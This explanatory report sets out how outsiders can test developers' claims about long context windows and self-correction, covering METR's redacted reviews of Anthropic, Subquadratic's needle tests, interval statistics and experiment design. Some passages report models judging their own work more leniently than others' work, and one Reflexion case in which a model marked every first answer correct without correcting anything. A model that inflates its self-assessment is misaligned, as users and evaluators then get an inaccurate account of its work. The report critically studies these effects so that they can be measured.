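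Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

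That right is valuable because readers might otherwise have thought the published evidence was complete. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same access might therefore have reached a different estimate, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

A companion document shows why outside access to the original matters. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the public version, which acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. It thought a higher figure plausible, though it considered its estimate more likely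 too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public statement may well have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. An 80.0% average over two input lengths similarly leaves out the result at each length, but Anthropic published those figures two months later.

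In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR reached this finding even though Anthropic had privately shared the survey questions, some internal monitoring results and five passages missing from the public report, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows.

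No comparable review of context length or self-correction is known. On similar terms, an evaluator could look up the lengths at which Anthropic trained a model, rerun GraphWalks at a million tokens, and use logs of real agent work to count how often self-correction fixed errors and how often it introduced them. Even a heavily redacted report could include accuracy at each length, with error ranges, because those figures reveal little about how to build the model.

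### What the law and the White House accord require

Anthropic says it ran most of the tests in its September card in-house. It also brings in outside evaluators under a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These rules contain few requirements about long context or self-correction.

The California act requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish basic facts such as its release date, supported languages, kinds of output and intended uses. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. The required disclosures do not include context length or self-correction. Developers may remove trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

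Annex XII of the EU's AI Act requires developers to tell companies that build on their models the maximum size of inputs and outputs, such as the length of the context window. The annex doesn't require them to report how accurate the model is at that size, and they don't have to make the information public.

Outside auditors may soon see more. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December, to implement a voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor of internal controls might check that a company follows its own testing procedures without checking whether a model can read a million tokens accurately. How much the public learns will also depend on whether the auditors can disclose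 what a company has made them leave out, as METR could.

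## How an outsider can test a context-window claim

Testing a context window takes far less access than METR had at Anthropic. An outsider only has to send the model long texts and mark its replies. Appen, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran such a test in June 2026 on commission from Subquadratic. It used a single-needle task from RULER, with 50 texts at each of four lengths. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) reports that the model returned the hidden value exactly in all 50 texts at both 1 million and 2 million tokens, and in 49 of 50 at both 6 million and 12 million.

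Sources disagree about which model produced the two longest results. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani attribute them to a "nano variant", while Ramirez and colleagues attribute them to SubQ-1.1-Small, as does Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026). If the nano variant is a separate, smaller model, Appen tested the Small model only up to 2 million tokens. One figure caption in the company's report gives 100% at all four lengths, which is probably a mistake, since the rest of the report gives 98% for the two longest.

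The model tested, whichever it was, could probably retrieve facts from nearly all of a 12-million-token input. If it had silently dropped a tenth of every text, and the needles lay at evenly spread depths, it would have scored 49 or better only about 3% of the time. But the test doesn't show whether the model could combine facts at that length. For SubQ-1.1-Small, Ramirez and colleagues report results on the full set of RULER tasks only at 128,000 tokens. They also trained that model partly on synthetic retrieval tasks like the ones in this test.

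### Why researchers doubted SubQ

Subquadratic's launch in May divided researchers. *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model* reports that the company published three benchmark results, each from a single run. Commentator Dan McAteer said the company's SubQ model was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer, the design behind most language models, or "AI Theranos", after the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. John Rysana, an AI researcher, thought it was ordinary subquadratic attention done well and very unlikely to be fake.

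A buyer should test the model on sale and ignore scores from research versions. In Subquadratic's launch results, the research version scored 83 on MRCR, but the production model scored 65.9 when a third party checked it.

Will Depue, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that SubQ was an adapted open model, and Subquadratic's Alex Whedon confirmed that the company had started from open weights. Depue also wrote that SubQ's speed-ups and its claim of linear growth "don't seem to line up". However, the two published speed-ups for attention, which Subquadratic measured itself, are roughly consistent with linear growth. They are 7.2-fold at 128,000 tokens and 52.2-fold at a million. A linear method's advantage over a quadratic one should grow in proportion to the length of the input, so 7.2-fold at 128,000 tokens should become about 56-fold at a million.

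The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reported that Appen's results supported much of what Subquadratic had said, and listed a 56-fold speed-up among those results. In Subquadratic's own report, that figure is for one attention layer in isolation. A complete model also does other computation, so a customer would see a smaller speed-up. Depue remained unconvinced that Subquadratic had solved the quadratic bottleneck. A needle test could not have settled this, because it measures accuracy, not how computation grows with context length.

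Dotson reports that Savant has been generally available since 2 December, so outsiders can now test its window of 4 million tokens. The general release largely answers some sceptics, who had asked why a model so cheap to run was available only to selected users. The window is still far short of the 50 million tokens that Subquadratic had targeted for the end of 2026.

### How much 50 samples can show

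A model that gets 49 of 50 texts right may have been partly lucky, so its true success rate could be lower than 98%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result.

The usual formula, which gave the margin of 2.2 points for Mythos 5 on DeepSearchQA, works well for a test with many questions, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against it below a few hundred. For a perfect score it gives an interval of zero width, as if 50 successes proved that the model never fails. They recommend the Wilson interval, which corrects for small samples, or a Bayesian one. The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, is also safe but tends to be wider than necessary. For Appen's results, the three methods give these ranges in per cent:

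| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 of 50 | 94.1 to 101.9 | 89.5 to 99.6 | 89.4 to 99.9 |
| 50 of 50 | 100 to 100 | 92.9 to 100 | 92.9 to 100 |

The exact lower limit for a perfect score is easy to derive. A model with a true success rate of *p* gets 50 texts right in a row with probability *p*⁵⁰. Setting this to 2.5%, the share that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, gives

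*p* = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929.

So even the perfect scores at 1 and 2 million tokens are compatible with a model that misses one fact in 15.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows that the choice of method affects how often 95% confidence intervals contain the true rate. In its simulations with 50 right-or-wrong answers, Wilson intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the data, did so only 88% of the time. The difference was smaller on data from real evaluations, at 96% for Wilson intervals and 94% for the bootstrap.

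Appen's numbers also can't show whether accuracy fell between 2 million and 12 million tokens. A model that misses one needle in 25 would still find 49 or more of 50 about 40% of the time. A tester using the exact method would need about 370 texts without a miss to show that a model finds more than 99% of needles.

### Building a harder test

The tester should publish the rule for success before the first call, so that neither side can choose a convenient threshold afterwards. Suppose the rule requires the lower end of the Wilson interval to exceed 90%. With 50 texts, only a perfect score passes, so SubQ's 49 would fail. With 200 texts, a model can make up to 11 mistakes and still pass. Time-outs, refusals and error messages should count as failures, because a customer would get no answer.

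The same record needs the exact model version. The example code in Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* calls "subq-savant-1.4", and "Savant" alone would be ambiguous if the company later releases a 1.5. The record also needs the date, the prompts, the reasoning setting, the output limit, and the rule for marking answers. Verma applied three marking programs to the same answers to mathematics problems and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. For a context test, the simplest protection against such differences is to ask for short answers in a fixed format and keep every reply so that others can mark them again.

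The texts should be new to the model. RULER makes this easy because its program generates fresh inputs for a chosen length and tokenizer. Real books make more natural filler, but a model may have learned them in training. Mai and Attia describe a partial remedy: ∞Bench, another test, replaces the names of the main characters in its novels. A tester can go further by inserting invented facts, such as a random number of crates in a delivery, which the model can't recall from training.

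To check for truncation, the tester can put a unique code in every stretch of 100,000 tokens, so that a 4-million-token text has 40 codes, including one near each end. The tester then asks the model for the code at a given position. If the model repeatedly misses codes from the first million tokens but finds all the others, the system is probably discarding the beginning. Randomly scattered misses suggest ordinary errors of attention. The tester can also check that the token count on the provider's bill matches the length of the text.

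Returning codes tests only retrieval. A harder question should require information from every part of the input. For example, the tester could divide a long warehouse diary into 40 parts, record one delivery of one to nine crates in each, and ask the model how many crates arrived in total. The arithmetic is easy, but a model that overlooks one delivery will get the total wrong.

The same 40 deliveries should then appear in a diary of only 8,000 tokens. Unlike in GraphWalks, the number of items stays the same and only the amount of surrounding text changes. If the model fails on the short diaries too, the problem is adding up the deliveries, not the diary's length.

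Each long diary has a short twin, so the tester can compare results in pairs. Suppose the model answers correctly on 48 of the 50 short diaries and 36 of the 50 long ones. In 13 pairs it is right only on the short diary, and in one pair only on the long one. If length made no difference, those 14 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur less than once in 500 tests. Fifty pairs are enough to detect a drop this large, but not a drop of two or three percentage points.

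Independent tests often stop well short of the advertised lengths. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* (2025) compared ten models with stated windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens. It limited inputs to 128,000 tokens, counted by splitting the text at spaces, so that every model could take them. This made the comparison fair but left the claims about millions of tokens untested. To check such a claim, a tester needs inputs of increasing length, up to nearly the stated limit, perhaps at a quarter, half and 95% of it.

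### Telling a large window from a hidden search

An interface returns only an answer, so a customer can't see whether the model attended to the whole text or whether software searched it first and gave the model only a few pages. Either system could score 100% on a needle test. Several kinds of question can help tell them apart, though none is conclusive.

One kind of test depends on order. In MRCR, for example, the model must reproduce a particular reply, such as the second, from several given to identical requests. A search by meaning finds all of those replies but cannot identify the second unless the system also stored their positions. A tester can also use a log in which identically worded lines switch a machine on and off, and ask for the machine's state just before a certain alarm.

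A tester can also ask for an exact count, such as the number of times a text mentions late payments, using versions with 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 mentions. A system that always retrieves the 16 most relevant passages may count correctly up to about 16 and then level off. A summary made in advance would probably not contain the count. A model that reads everything may also miscount, but its errors should grow gradually, with no fixed ceiling on its counts. A recursive language model could count perfectly by writing a program, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the text was in the context window.

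Keyword search has trouble finding facts that share no words with the question, like those in NoLiMa. Search by meaning may still find them, so the link between the fact and the question should be indirect. To check whether the system is working from a summary, the tester can ask about a trivial detail, such as the colour of a door mentioned once in the middle of a long report. It helps to load the text first and send the question in a later message, so that a system that has already condensed the text can't have used the question to choose which details to keep.

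A developer could build a memory system good enough to pass all of these tests. That would be fine for many customers, since they care about the answers. The distinction matters when a developer advertises or charges for a model that attends to millions of tokens at once.

### What response times reveal

The time a model takes to produce its first token is a clue to how it handles the input, because prefill accounts for most of the delay on a very long text. Subquadratic reports that Savant takes 10.28 seconds at 1 million tokens and 45.00 seconds at 4 million, so four times the input takes 4.4 times as long. If the time grew with the square of the length, it would be 164 seconds. Ignoring fixed delays, the two times fit

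*T* = 9.96*n* + 0.32*n*²,

with *n* in millions of tokens and *T* in seconds. At 4 million tokens, the quadratic part accounts for only about 5 of the 45 seconds. This is close to the linear growth that Subquadratic claims for its attention method. But any two points will fit a curve like this one, so an outsider should measure more lengths and repeat each several times.

Epoch AI has published a good model for such a test, using closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent texts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, at six to nine lengths per model, and told the model to reply only "OK". Reasoning was off, since hidden reasoning would have delayed the first visible token. Epoch sent the lengths in shuffled order, so that a busy hour on the servers would not affect only the long texts, and repeated each length 5 to 14 times. It then compared a straight line with the curve

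*T* = α + β*x* + γ*x*²,

where *x* is the input in millions of tokens and γ measures the quadratic growth.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, γ was 10.4, so the quadratic term makes up 10.4 of the 22.6 seconds the curve gives for a million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 5, γ was close to zero, with a 95% interval of −1.2 to 1.3. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' architecture, so this result is some of the best public evidence that full attention plays a smaller part in Sonnet 5 than in OpenAI's models. The result for Claude Opus 5 is inconclusive because its interval, −6.3 to 9.7, includes both zero and the 8.0 that Epoch found for GPT-5.6 Terra.

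Timing can't rule out a hidden search, because a system that indexes a new text before searching it also has to process every token once, so its delay would grow roughly linearly with the text's length too. A delay that hardly grew with the length of a new text would be more suspicious, because the system might not be processing most of it.

Caching can be an innocent cause of the same flat line. Providers store the processed form of recent prompts, so a request that begins with the same text can skip most of the processing. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used response times to detect caching and found seven providers that shared stored prompts between users. A tester who sends a popular benchmark text might therefore get a fast reply because another user sent it recently. A tester can avoid this by putting a new random number near the start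 of each request, because the stored version is usable only up to the first difference. Epoch did this, deliberately leaving about 2,000 cacheable tokens before the number, and confirmed from the providers' own counts that no more than that came from the cache.

Extra hardware is harder to detect. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference*, ran Llama 3 405B with ordinary dense attention. The model needs about 60 seconds for 128,000 tokens and 1,200 seconds for a million on one server with eight H100 chips, but it processed a million tokens in 77 seconds on 16 such servers. If a provider used one server for the shorter text and 16 for the longer one, an outsider would see the time rise from 60 to 77 seconds while the input grew about eightfold, so a model with quadratic attention would appear to scale better than linearly.

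Price is a rough check on that trick. The run on 16 servers used about 2.7 hours of H100 time, which costs far more than the 10 cents Savant charges per million tokens. But Llama 3 405B, the model in that run, may be much larger than Savant, and a start-up may sell below cost to win customers. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 on requests above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges a flat rate. This pricing difference fits the difference in their response times, but Epoch cautions that prices don't necessarily follow costs.

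### What a full test costs

Running all 13 RULER tasks at 4 million tokens, with 500 samples of each, would take 6,500 requests and 26 billion input tokens. The input would cost $2,600 at Savant's list price of $0.10 per million tokens. At $5 per million, which is less than Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, it would cost $130,000, if a model at that price accepted such long inputs. At 45 seconds per request, one after another, the test would take more than three days even if every answer were a single token.

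| Test at 4 million tokens | Input tokens | At $0.10 per million | At $5 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks, 500 samples each | 26 billion | $2,600 | $130,000 |
| 13 tasks, 50 samples each | 2.6 billion | $260 | $13,000 |
| Tracing and aggregation only, 500 samples each | 6 billion | $600 | $30,000 |

The smaller samples make each task's score less precise. If a model gets 90% of the answers right, the Wilson interval runs from 87.1% to 92.3% with 500 samples and from 78.6% to 95.7% with 50. Two models with true rates of 95% and 85% would usually look different with 500 samples each, but with 50, a gap that size could easily be chance. The average over all 13 tasks would still be accurate to within about two points because it uses 650 answers, but a buyer could learn little from it about how well the model handles aggregation.

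It may therefore be better to drop some tasks than to run all of them with fewer samples. Running only the three tracing and aggregation tasks, with 500 samples each, costs less than a quarter as much as running the full set.

Asking many questions about the same text saves even more, because Savant's cached input costs $0.01 per million tokens. Fifty questions about one text of 4 million tokens would cost about $2.40, compared with $20 for one question about each of 50 such texts. But Bowyer and colleagues explain that answers about the same passage are not independent, because some texts are easier than others. Fifty right answers about one easy text are therefore weaker evidence than one right answer about each of 50 texts, and the confidence interval has to allow for that. Asking a few questions about each of many texts is a reasonable compromise. The timing test needs separate, uncached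 requests.

In May, Subquadratic said that running RULER at 128,000 tokens had cost $8 on SubQ and about $2,600 on Claude Opus, a ratio of 325 to 1. Nobody could check this because the company had not yet published prices. At the prices now published, the same test with 500 samples per task would cost about $83 on Savant and $4,160 on a model priced at $5 per million tokens, a ratio of 50 to 1. That saving is still large, and customers can actually get it, though Savant is a different model from SubQ.

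### What open weights add

A tester who has a model's weights can directly check several things that a tester using an interface can only infer. The tester chooses the hardware, so nobody else can add servers for longer texts, and can turn caching off. The tester also installs all the software, so the model can't rely on a hidden search. The weights stay the same between tests, whereas a provider can change what runs behind an interface.

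The tester can also read the model's design directly. Epoch had to infer from response times how Claude handles long inputs, but anyone can look up Kimi K3's mix of layers. The tester can see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, too. If the tester changes one number on page 2, the shift in those probabilities at the end of the text shows whether that page influences the answer. The size of the shift is more informative than a right or wrong mark, so a test needs fewer samples.

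Kimi K3 would be a good candidate for a tester with enough hardware to run such a large model on a million tokens. Subquadratic said in May that it would not release its weights, so Savant's customers have to rely on the interface.

A model may still score differently on the tester's own machines than on the developer's service. Verma cites a survey that ran identical weights on five inference engines, the programs that execute a model. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics varied by 16.6 percentage points. A careful tester would therefore also send some of the same texts through the developer's interface and compare the answers.

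## How an outsider can test a self-correction claim

A test of self-correction needs at least two graded answers per question, rather than the one that a context window test needs, because the claim is about what changes between the first answer and the last. A final score alone can rise for reasons unrelated to a model finding its own mistakes.

### Other reasons for a higher score

Suppose a model scores 80% with a single answer and 85% after three rounds of review. The gain may not come from self-correction. The reviews used extra computation, and new attempts using the same amount might have produced the same gain. The review prompt may include an instruction missing from the first prompt, as in one of the *Self-Refine* tasks. A token limit may have weakened the first answer by cutting it short. Or the software may have stopped the reviews as soon as an answer matched the answer key,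 so the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, identified a less obvious cause of apparent self-correction. A marking program gives no credit if it can't find a final answer in the model's text. If the first attempt runs out of tokens before stating a result and the second ends with a clear "42", the program counts the second as a correction, even if the reasoning was leading to 42 both times. Two large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, gained up to 27.5 points from revision, but on questions where both answers were readable, the net change was zero in all five tests of these models.

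An outsider can reduce this effect by making the model use its saved reasoning to state an answer in a fixed format before any revision begins. In 14 tests, forcing readable answers this way closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and its effect on readable answers alone.

### Two answers to the same question

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Ask each question once, and save the answer with the exact prompt and settings.
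2. Return the saved answer to the model and ask it to find and correct any errors.
3. In a separate conversation, return the same saved answer with a neutral request, such as "Please re-answer."
4. Mark all the answers in random order, without telling the marker which came first.

Blind marking matters most for essays and proofs, where a marker who expects an improvement may see one. A neutral request to answer again shows whether the instruction to look for errors adds anything. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), "Please re-answer" worked better than a request to find problems in the previous answer on 30 competition mathematics problems, and about equally well on programming tasks.

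Now suppose the test has 1,000 questions. After revision, 60 answers go from wrong to right and 40 go from right to wrong, so accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. McNemar's test ignores the 900 questions whose result stayed the same. It measures how surprising a 60–40 split would be if changes in the two directions were equally likely:

*z* = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0.

A result is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96, so this gain is barely significant. The exact version of the test, which treats the 100 changes as coin tosses, gives a probability of 5.7%, slightly above the 5% cutoff. The 95% range for the true gain is about 0 to 4 points.

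The same 2-point gain can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on the number of repairs and losses behind it. With 25 repairs and 5 losses, *z* is 3.7, but with 220 repairs and 200 losses it is 1.0. If a developer publishes only "80% before, 82% after", readers can't tell these cases apart. They also can't run a paired test, and a test that treats the two scores as unrelated samples gives a *z* of only about 1.1.

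*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* applies McNemar's test to real results. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the logical formulas, the published percentages correspond to 42 repairs and no losses among 234 questions, a *z* of 6.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, they correspond to 22 repairs and 17 losses among 200 questions, a *z* of 0.8, so the model's small gain there could easily be chance.

### The same budget spent on fresh attempts

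A significant gain shows that revising is better than stopping at the first answer, but not that it is a good use of compute. Testing that requires a baseline that uses the same amount of compute, usually a vote among fresh attempts.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, shows how to build this baseline cheaply. The model writes 16 independent answers to each question. The tester then repeatedly draws smaller groups from these 16 and takes a vote in each, which gives the accuracy of voting at every budget up to 16 answers. Each revision method competes against the vote that costs the same number of written tokens, including those spent on critiques. On 150 competition mathematics problems, three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 scored, in per cent:

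| Parameters | One answer | Self-Refine, three rounds | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3 billion | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 billion | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

For the largest model, Self-Refine used nearly five times as many tokens as a single answer and got the same score. The two methods also tied at all three model sizes on a set of grade-school problems. So many exact ties suggest that most revisions didn't change the answer, though the scores would also match if revisions fixed as many answers as they broke. In 36 comparisons covering seven methods, no method did significantly better than the vote, and in ten the method did significantly worse.

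Mirzaei also tested the model's judgement separately. The model wrote eight answers and chose the one it considered best, and Mirzaei compared that choice with the most common answer among the eight. On the competition problems, the most common answer beat the smallest model's choice by 58.0% to 46.7%, but beat the largest model's choice by only 72.7% to 71.3%. Judgement seems to improve quickly with model size, so these results may not hold for frontier models.

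Gu and colleagues found that voting also beat repeated revision for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model. The later revisions resembled the earlier answers too closely, and the model generated much less reasoning before writing them. The comparison is therefore slightly unfair to revision, because it matched the number of answers and not the tokens used. Longer inputs were not the main reason revision did worse, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to programming questions did not lower accuracy.

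*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The model writes eight answers, revises each over four rounds, and then takes a vote among the revised answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 58.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems this way, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised answers. But each round takes three model calls per answer, so the revised version needs 104 calls per question, while the plain vote needs 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of starting answers but not the total computing.

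Two other details suggest that error-finding explains little of that gain. Without the separate critique step, the score was still 55.6%. The model's single answers were right only 26.2% of the time, while Mirzaei's version of the model, at the same size, got 47.3% on problems from the same set. Mirzaei's version was trained to follow instructions, but the one Bilal and colleagues used may not have been. If it wasn't, the revision rounds may mostly have made up for weak first drafts.

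A vote works only if answers can match exactly. For programs, a tester can instead run several fresh attempts through the same tests and keep the one that passes the most tests. For an essay or a research plan, someone has to choose among the attempts, and a blind human judge is the safest option.

### Planting known errors

A tester can plant errors to measure noticing, locating and repairing separately. For example, the tester changes 5 × 16 = 80 to 5 × 16 = 96 in a worked solution and carries the mistake through to the final answer. The tester mixes these faulty solutions with an equal number of correct ones and asks the model which are wrong. Without the correct ones, a model that called everything wrong would get full marks for noticing. To test locating, the tester asks for the first wrong step in each faulty solution. To test repair alone, the tester tells the model which step that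 is and asks it to continue from just before it.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests a variant that uses the models' own errors. An answer key, called an oracle, identifies the wrong answers, so the models only have to locate and repair the mistakes in them. In the December 2026 version of the paper, eight open models gained 15 to 31% in this setting. When the models also had to recognize which answers were wrong, the method only matched or modestly beat ordinary revision. A tester could check that the models really locate errors by adding a control that goes back to a randomly chosen step.

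Planted errors can also show whether a model treats its own work more leniently than other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model's self-correction blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers the right answer 80% of the time from a user's error and 28% of the time from its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct the error but did not do so unprompted. Reasoning models had little or no blind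 spot.

These figures probably exaggerate how often the problem arises in use, because someone other than the model wrote the errors. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as a user's errors, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known how to fix the rest.

Chen, Su and colleagues (*The Self-Correction Illusion*, 2026) put the same wrong claim in the model's own thoughts, a user's message, a tool's output or a memory entry, and scored whether the model explicitly identified it as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 53% of mathematics tasks when the claim was in its own thoughts and in 93% when it was in a memory entry. Moving the claim out of the model's thoughts significantly increased the rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, each with 30 problems.

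The final answers hardly changed, though, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the error. Tsui, by contrast, found a large difference in final answers. The results may differ because Chen, Su and colleagues told the model in every version to audit its reasoning, while many of Tsui's models ended their reply after the error. A tester should therefore score both the final answer and whether the model reports the error to the user.

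Most commercial services don't let customers write the beginning of the model's reply, so an outsider can't run Tsui's main test on them. But anyone can ask a model to review its work in the same conversation, then paste that work into a new conversation as a user's text and ask again. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a test like this on software repairs. In a new conversation, the model rated a working repair higher than a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the repair appeared as the model's previous reply, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one reply.

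Models were most lenient toward work they had just produced and much less lenient toward work by others. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. A test that uses only errors made by others may therefore make a model look like a better judge of itself than it is.

### Removing feedback from an agent's loop

A coding agent may get feedback from tests, a web search, an error log and a second model that reviews its work. To find out which of these its corrections depend on, the tester reruns the task from the same starting files with one source removed. Agents vary from run to run, so each setup needs several runs. The final score should come from tests that the agent never sees in any setup.

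Removing the tests usually removes the retries they trigger, so the agent also uses less computation. The tester can keep the number of rounds equal by replacing each test report with "Please try again". If the agent does equally well, the improvement came from the extra attempts, not the reports. A report can also fail to help. Gu and colleagues show that, on one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept receiving the same error message and wrote an identical program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts.

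Removing one source at a time can mislead when the sources work together. In the Rust experiment by Shinn and colleagues, the full Reflexion loop scored 8 points higher than a single attempt, yet removing the tests lowered the loop's score by 16 points and removing the explanations lowered it by 8. With two sources, the tester can avoid this problem by running all four combinations, with and without each one.

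Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, compared three sources of correction on 150 competition questions. For each question, they took the majority vote of 16 answers from an open reasoning model. They collected eight more answers from further reasoning by the same model, from programs it wrote and ran, or from a second model, and replaced the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. With a threshold of six, the programs corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and made no correct vote wrong. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed a vote.

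This result favours running programs over thinking again, but writing a program is also a different way to solve a problem, so the benefit may not come from running it. More accurate second models corrected more votes, up to 9.0 per 100, but combining the two models never clearly beat a vote among the second model's eight answers alone. A developer that credits a reviewer with improving its agent should therefore report how well the reviewer does the whole task by itself.

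### Counting every round

For a claim about recursive self-correction, the tester needs the counts and the cost after every round. An invented record for 1,000 questions might look like this:

| Round | Right answers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Total tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 800 | – | – | 1,000 |
| 1 | 820 | 60 | 40 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 815 | 30 | 35 | 4,000 |
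| 3 | 808 | 20 | 27 | 5,500 |

A user who runs all three rounds gets 80.8% accuracy. A developer could quote the best round, 82.0%, or count a question as solved if any round got it right, which gives at least 86%. Both figures depend on an answer key the user doesn't have. Li reports the highest repair rate each model reached, which has the same weakness.

Choosing the number of rounds after seeing the scores also favors lucky results. With eight starting answers, the small Qwen model in *Refining Over Resampling* scored 25.0% with two rounds, 27.5% with three, 32.5% with four and 27.5% with five. The test has only 40 problems, so the best and worst scores are three problems apart.

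The tester should publish a stopping rule in advance, such as "stop when two answers in a row agree, or after four rounds". If the model decides when to stop, the record should include how often each round ran. On the smallest model Mirzaei tested, Reflexion never made a second attempt, because the model marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions. Reflexion therefore looked like a fairly accurate self-correction method that used little compute, even though it had not corrected any answers.

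When a self-correction loop runs until a score is high enough, a rise in that score is weak evidence of better work. A rise in a measure the loop does not use is stronger evidence. The slide-editing agent in *ACE* (2026) stops revising based on how well its slides follow the instructions. Revision also raised the slides' visual quality, which the stopping rule does not use, by 0.27 on a five-point scale. In blind comparisons, people preferred the corrected slides 82% of the time.

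### What hidden reasoning conceals

All these tests miss the drafts that a reasoning model rejects before it answers. Many commercial services hide that text or show only a summary, so an outsider can't count the drafts, see where an error arose, or tell whether the model corrected a faulty step or started over.

Hidden reasoning also complicates revision tests. Some systems discard the earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, and Gemini 2.5 keeps only a compressed version. The model then has to review its answer without the full reasoning behind it, and may miss an error it would otherwise have found. A tester who doesn't know what the service keeps can't interpret that failure.

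Visible reasoning is an incomplete record of self-correction. The models in *The Self-Correction Illusion* often fixed an error without mentioning it, so counting phrases such as "that was wrong" would miss many corrections. Conversely, Kang and colleagues found that most visible reflections changed nothing. If the model's weights are open, a tester can use the method from *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, restarting the model many times from points before and after a reflection to see whether it mattered.

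A model's later explanations are even weaker evidence. In Lee's handwriting experiment, DeepSeek V4 attributed its errors to its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations after it was given the writers' real ages. Yet it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six models when it made its judgements.

Through the interface, an outsider can see the answers, the response times and any count of reasoning tokens on the bill, and can often adjust the reasoning effort. Running the same questions at several effort levels shows whether extra reasoning helps, but not whether it does so by correcting errors. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning the models could use and found that allowing more did not consistently make them less lenient towards their own work.

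To show that a model corrected itself, a developer would have to provide every intermediate answer in order, the full reasoning, each tool's output, and the reason each round ended. The settings matter as much as the text. In records that Zhang checked, OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 right answers before and after revision. In 432 cases, the software had kept the first answer by default, without an explicit decision by the model, so the unchanged total doesn't show that the model was cautious. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached the token limit before finishing its reasoning in 650 of its 1,319 first attempts.

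If a developer fears that rivals could train on the raw reasoning, an outside evaluator could read the logs confidentially and publish only the numbers of repairs, losses and truncated attempts in each round.
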